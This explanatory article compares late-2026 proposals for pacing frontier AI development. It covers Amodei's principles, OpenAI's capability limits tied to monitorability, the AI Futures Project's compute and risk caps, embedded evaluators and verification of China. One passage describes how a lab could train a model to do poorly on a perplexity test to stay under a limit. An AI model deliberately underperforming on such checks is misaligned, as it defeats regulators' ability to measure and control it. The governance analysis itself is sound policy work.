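A rough calculation illustrates the two men's disagreement. Suppose a year of safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk of a catastrophe, and Anthropic's presence at the frontier brings dangerous models forward by six months. The world then loses half a year of that work, which leaves the total risk about 5 per cent higher. If Anthropic's example leads half the industry, measured by risk, to adopt practices that cut their risk by a fifth, the total falls by 10 per cent and the strategy reduces risk overall. If those practices cut it by only a twentieth, the total falls by 2.5 per cent and the strategy increases risk overall. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate", so he expects something closer to the second case.

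### Amodei's steps and principles

If good examples are not enough, the labs need limits that apply to all of them. In September, Amodei proposed three steps towards such limits. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not say how to measure the rate of progress.

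His November essay turns the first two steps into an outline for an American law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) give matching accounts of its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release, and reports serious incidents.
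2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. Regulators can block the training or deployment of a model that passes a capability threshold unless its safeguards have improved to match.

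Under the second principle, a regulator acts when it finds an unacceptable risk. The fifth puts more of the burden on the company, which would have to meet a higher standard simply because its model had become more capable. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He would have a qualified government agency set the thresholds and proposes none himself.

Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that the first two would have much effect. He thinks a company could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law but told the public little. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for California's AI safety law, SB 53, and a separate policy that it actually follows. His objection suggests that the power to block a model matters more than the reports, and that the law should specify which test results would trigger a block.

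### OpenAI's common limits

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. Its first principle is that developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and loosen the limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold.

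OpenAI wants to set the thresholds using perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other evaluations. The conditions for passing the first threshold would concern monitorability, or whether people can tell what a model is doing and why. In his earlier essay for OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki wrote that these conditions might be met by, for example, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

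Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI was more specific about enforcement in 2023, when its *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast capability grows each year, backed by a new organisation. A limit of fourfold growth a year, for example, would allow capability to double every six months. OpenAI also expected that the world would eventually need an international authority, like the one for nuclear energy, with power to inspect systems and require audits.

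A limit based on perplexity would also be awkward to enforce. A lab could stay within it and still make its model far more capable by teaching it to reason in writing, which does not improve perplexity. A lab close to the limit would want a bad score, so it might train its model to predict the test text poorly. An inspector would need a secret test text, access to the model and other tests that are hard to fail on purpose.

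### The AI Futures Project's plan

The AI Futures Project gives numbers and offers four options, from the simplest to the most demanding. It assumes that the US government enforces the rules.

The first is a temporary pause, in which labs must spend all their computing power on serving outside customers. They could keep earning money from existing models but not train new ones.

Under the second proposal, labs would spend at least 70 per cent of their computing power on customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, labs would have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with a few exceptions. A lab that used its safety share to improve its models would then pay the full cost of work that its competitors could also use. The safety share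 would start at about 5 per cent, in case labs found a way to misuse it.

The third option is a longer version of Amodei's waiting period. Labs would wait perhaps nine months after they finished training a model before using it in AI research. If capability doubles every four months, the newest model would be nearly five times as capable as one finished nine months earlier. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development could easily accept this rule, because they would expect it to slow research very little.

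The fourth is a limit on risk itself. Several independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of people's control over their future, and the company would have to keep it below about 1 per cent a month. Even at that limit, three companies that each ran this risk for 18 months would together have about a 42 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe. The authors call the threshold enormously high, and compare it with American aviation rules that allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. They chose it by asking how far the United States could reduce the risk on its own while staying ahead of China.

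| Proposal | Measure | Threshold | Who checks or enforces | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's three steps | Safety practices and the rate of progress, with no agreed metric | None given | Embedded evaluators, later governments | First step voluntary, the others need governments |
| Amodei's five principles | Tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards | 60 to 90 days before use in research; an agency sets the rest | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Federal law, with power to block models |
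| OpenAI's two principles | Perplexity and other evaluations | None given; the first depends on monitorability | Nobody named | None specified |
| AI Futures Project | Use of computing power, age of research models, or estimated risk | For example 70 and 25 per cent, nine months, or 1 per cent a month | Auditors inside the labs, backed by the US government | Government requirement |

An auditor can count computing power much more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. A rule about computing power also applies equally to every company, whereas a government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it disliked. But the AI Futures Project prefers a limit on estimated risk if a government can run it well. Fixed shares of computing power would slow research most at lower capability levels, when the danger is smaller, and would not reward a lab for choosing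 a safer design.

The group is confident that strict limits should start no later than when AI can do all software engineering. Its members' median estimates for when this will happen fall between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start strict limits now, but all favour trying moderate limits immediately so that auditors and companies can learn how to use them.

### What the labs have agreed so far

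*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter signed by 1,134 lab employees, asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It requested the means to slow down but left open when anyone should use them. Leaving that open probably helped so many people agree to sign, but it also means that their signatures don't show support for any particular limit.

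Amodei published his three steps on 12 September. Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and matched the first step. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied, "Dario is right," but committed xAI to nothing specific. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported that month, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. It could make the companies easier to inspect, but it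 does not set a pace for AI development.

Amodei welcomed the accord but does not think voluntary promises are enough. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that the public would be in danger if even one company broke its commitments.

### Whether evaluators can see enough

Embedded evaluators are the part of these plans that labs have begun to put into practice. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. They would check whether a company follows its safety rules, report incidents and help assess both how it trains models and the finished product. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

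A lab is more likely to hold back if it can be sure that its rivals are doing so too. Suppose two labs each gain 3 points of benefit a month when both are careful and 1 point when both race, while a lab that races against a careful rival gains 4. A lab that secretly breaks their agreement gains an extra point a month until the rival finds out and races too. After that, it gains 2 points a month less than under the agreement. If the rival finds out after one month, the cheating lab's extra gain is gone two weeks later. If the rival takes six months, the cheating lab stays better off for another three months, which in this industry is easily long enough to take the lead.

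METR assessed Anthropic and found that the company had sped up more than its August report suggested. This shows that outsiders with access can correct a company's account of itself.

Mowshowitz reports that the labs are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. He thinks they mean well but have found it expensive and annoying to protect their trade secrets with outsiders in the building. Labs have a legitimate reason for some of this secrecy, since the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report might have helped other developers go faster. One solution is to let evaluators see nearly everything and publish only their conclusions, but then rivals have to trust the evaluators. A law could require the access and let evaluators complain to a regulator when a company refuses.

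### Why the labs can't simply agree to slow down

Competition law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because customers would get less choice and pay more. Labs that agreed to hold back better models could look like a cartel, even if they did it for safety. Amodei is probably referring to this problem when he admits that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

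A company can still delay its own model without asking anyone, and labs can share research on safeguards. Amodei wants labs to work on common standards voluntarily while Congress considers a law. A testing standard seems easier to defend in court than an agreement not to train a model before a certain date. If a law requires a delay, the companies no longer need to agree on one themselves.

Labs can also promise to slow down if everyone else does. Anthropic made such a promise in June, and Tech Trenches dismisses it, arguing that one rival will always refuse and so Anthropic will never have to keep it. This is a fair objection to any pledge that needs every lab to join. Even if each of five rivals had an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time. OpenAI's argument for shared standards has the same problem. Mint's *‘People must remain in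 control of future’* quotes the company as saying that they would stop cautious developers from being at "a competitive disadvantage", but this is true only if less cautious developers have to follow them too.

### Checking on China

An American law would bind only American labs. The AI Futures Project thinks that domestic rules could provide at most a year or so of extra time before China caught up, while an international agreement could provide years and potentially decades. China might also follow the American example, since its government has its own reasons to want safe AI.

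Any agreement would be much harder to verify in China than in California. The US government can punish an American company that lies to an auditor, and the company's employees can report the lie. A national government could interfere with inspectors' equipment or train models in undeclared data centres. The AI Futures Project therefore wants hardware that can show what a data centre is doing, including devices that monitor its network traffic, and chips modified to run models but not train them. None of this hardware is ready for such an agreement. If the US and China had to slow down before it was ready, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips to reassure the other.

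A long agreement also creates a danger, because both countries could keep building data centres while they held back training, then use all that computing power at once if the agreement collapsed.

Amodei wants to protect the American lead in the meantime. He would block shipments of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and make it harder to steal or distil American models. A larger lead would give American labs more time to be careful. It could also make China less willing to cooperate, because the Chinese government has less reason to accept a limit on AI from a country trying to keep it behind. Amodei has praised a first step towards cooperation, a hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other.

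### The case against a common slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September 2026 that the industry doesn't need to slow down together. He pointed to Meta's decision to hold back a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. A lab knows its models better than a regulator does, and it can delay the one that has a problem without holding up others that don't. This argument is good when the lab itself would suffer the harm. It is weaker when most of the harm would fall on other people, or when the lab has failed to notice the problem, as OpenAI did in May.

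Trump argues that China could close the gap if strict rules slowed American companies. If the American lead is two months, rather than the six to 12 that Amodei gives, a long halt would put China ahead, and the United States might not be able to recover. This risk is the best argument against a complete pause. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is much less risky because researchers could keep working with their older models. But Trump has shown little interest in a compromise, and in September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

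Google, one of Anthropic's largest competitors, has also continued, and says its latest Gemini 4 model ranks first on an index of coding agents. Constantin reports that on 29 November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress. In an essay the next day, Amodei asked for a legal limit on self-improvement. If only Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down, at least one American lab, Google, would be able to move ahead.

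Other opponents think the rules would mainly protect the companies proposing them. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* says that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". In Freedom Bunker's article, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that large labs can afford large legal teams and would write the rules themselves. He also says that Amodei writes for pages about making AI trustworthy without discussing the officials who would have power over it.

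The cost of compliance would favour large companies. If the rules cost each lab $100 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.15 per cent of its revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a newcomer with revenue of $500 million would pay 20 per cent. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but this only postpones the problem until one of them reaches the frontier.

Other parts of the plan would hurt the leaders most. A capability threshold stops the most advanced lab first and gives the rest time to catch up. Companies that want protection also tend to ask for a national law that overrides stricter state laws, and for immunity from lawsuits if they follow it. Amodei now wants states to be free to go further and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's position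 was less clear in October, when someone leaked a draft bill it had been promoting. One of its top lobbyists then promised to revise what the draft said about state laws. The article also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who replied to the critics that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas the argument about AI is public.

### Responses since 30 November

Amodei's proposals have had little support from the American right. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative National Review, says they have met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

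Critics on the left think the proposals by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, are too weak. On 30 November, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Under a ban, regulators would not need to choose a new threshold for each generation of models, but they would still have to decide which models count as superintelligent before a lab had finished training one. To do that, they would need much of the testing and access that Amodei is asking for.

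Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability, but wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Such a pause would address Amodei's objection that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but not his other two reasons against pausing, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely.

Congress has passed no such law, and Republicans have mostly followed Trump. This could change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House and the Senate. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders want an AI bill and that voters showed their unhappiness with the technology in the midterm elections. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, so Democrats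 would need many Republicans to join them.
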